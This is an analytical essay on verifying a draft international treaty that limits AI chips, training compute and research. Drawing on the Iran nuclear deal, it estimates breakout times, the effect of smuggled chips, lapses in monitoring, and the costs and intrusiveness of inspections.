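A prohibited training run could get a head start by building on an existing model. Iran could meet its 300 kg uranium limit by selling the surplus, storing it abroad or diluting it. This would not work for model weights, because inspectors cannot know that they have every copy. The closest equivalent to the uranium limit is a low ceiling on permitted training. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a new lawful model would have at most 1 per cent of the training compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Older models may offer a much bigger head start. Grok 4's training used an estimated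 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as much as that run.

Undeclared chips matter more when the limit on declared chips is tight. Adding 20,000 undeclared chips would shorten the run from 29 days to 24 for a party with 100,000 declared chips, but from 289 days to 96 for a party with 10,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled to China, enough to finish the run in about four days. A state could also train only on undeclared chips, so a cap gives little warning until the verifier has found most of the chips that already exist.

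**Seizure.** Monitored chips normally stay in the country that owns them, and its government can expel the inspectors and use the chips for a prohibited training run. Everyone would know at once, but a million chips could finish the run in three days, and other governments might need 30 days to respond. A calculation of breakout time has to include every chip that a government could seize, whatever the chips are doing now.

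The Iran agreement dealt with this problem by taking surplus equipment apart. The centrifuges were stored away from the enrichment halls, and workers removed the pipes and vacuum pumps that would have let Iran restart them quickly. An AI agreement could likewise require surplus chips to be stored without their servers and network equipment, or in another country. If a government needed four months to rebuild the cluster, as xAI did to convert its Memphis factory, that delay would matter far more than the three days of computing.

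### After six months without inspectors

Monitoring of an AI agreement could also break down. The table compares what inspectors could learn if they returned to a country after six months without access or working instruments.

| Target | What they could establish | What they might never know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many registered chips are still there | Whether somebody altered them; where any missing ones went |
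| Training runs | The most computation that the known chips could have done | Whether they trained a prohibited model |
| Model weights | Which model a monitored cluster runs now | Whether anyone copied the weights, and how many copies exist |

Inspectors would need to recount the registered chips and find out how many more the country had acquired in the meantime. The IAEA lost the equivalent figure for centrifuges in Iran, which makes its own. Most countries import AI chips, so inspectors could recover the figure from foreign manufacturers and customs records, though this would work less well for a country that makes chips itself. Inspectors would also have to re-examine any security hardware, because a chip that is still in its proper place may no longer be secure.

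Inspectors could only infer an unrecorded training run from indirect evidence, but the number of chips limits how large the run could be. In six months, 100,000 chips at 40 per cent utilization could do 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. At the same utilization, 10,000 chips could do 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, less than one such run requires.

For a gap of length g, the largest number of chips that could not complete a prohibited run of H FLOP is

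N = H/(g · a · u)

Completing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in six months takes about 15,900 chips. A cap below this number protects an agreement against a loss of monitoring of that length, although a violator with a head start or hidden chips could still finish the run. When monitoring resumed, inspectors would also have to assume that part of a run had taken place. A party with 10,000 chips might have completed 63 per cent of the run and would need only 107 more days to finish it.

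If chips had kept recording snapshots of their memory during the gap, inspectors might recover most of the evidence later. That would require the owner not to alter the firmware and to keep the snapshots' underlying data. Iran's removal of the IAEA's equipment shows how easily a government can end such an arrangement.

Even a few minutes' gap in monitoring can permanently weaken verification of model weights, because no later search can prove that nobody copied them. Inspectors could start a new record for models trained after their return, but they would have to treat every older model as possibly copied.

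### Three limits in one treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits chips, training and research, and each limit makes up for some weaknesses of the others. Moving chips into monitored sites slows anyone who trains elsewhere. The limits on training FLOP restrict what the monitored chips may do and keep new lawful models from giving a prohibited run a large head start. The research limits are meant to slow the improvement in algorithms that would make the other two obsolete.

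Monitoring medium-sized runs also helps enforce the research limits. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved training methods, perhaps from a published list, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of prohibited research. The draft also relies on interviews, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

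The low ceiling on training gives other governments some time to respond to a violation. A government that seized 100,000 monitored chips would need 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If the dangerous level is near that figure, other governments would have about four weeks, but if it is close to 10²⁴, they would have only hours.

Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for finding secret violations would not stop an open one. To respond to open violations, they rely on diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and leave governments free to go further and disrupt the development themselves. Export controls would be the first measure against countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

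### What the limits would cost

Inspections would probably be a small part of the cost. In 2025, the IAEA put the cost of its additional work in Iran at €10.4 million a year. A party that put 90,000 of its 100,000 chips into storage would lose far more, about $1.6 billion worth of computing a year at the rental price of about $2 an hour used earlier.

The draft treaty avoids much of this loss by letting monitored chips keep running existing models. But a government that seized these chips would find them ready to use, so this arrangement has a shorter breakout time. Slow network links between small groups of chips are a possible compromise, because a government would have to rewire the site before it could train a large model efficiently.

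The treaty's intrusiveness is harder to reduce because inspectors would need access to almost every group of more than 16 H100s, including those used by companies and universities with no interest in frontier AI. Daley's warning about espionage is especially relevant, since most of a country's AI computing power would be at known sites.

Iran has made similar complaints about nuclear inspections. It told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and insisted that the agency keep what it learned confidential. Western governments reply that Iran's safeguards obligations do not depend on such conditions.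 Other governments have seen a state's declared nuclear sites bombed, and may hesitate to gather their most valuable chips where rivals can locate them. The draft's provision for disrupting a violator's AI development would add to that worry.

Enforcing limits on research would mean monitoring people as well as buildings. The staffing looks manageable, since 50 interviewers could see 10,000 researchers a year if each saw 200. But the researchers would work under surveillance, possibly for decades, and some useful work would become illegal. Scher and colleagues want to keep the restrictions narrow and exempt safe, specialized systems such as self-driving cars, but such exemptions don't clearly cover general improvements in training. A method that makes a hospital's diagnostic model cheaper to train may do the same for a prohibited model.

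Their main defence is that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks in fields such as nuclear power. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower could accept all the calculations about chips and still reject the treaty as too burdensome. A government with that view might prefer a chip register and monitoring of the largest training runs, which would give it some warning without restricting research.
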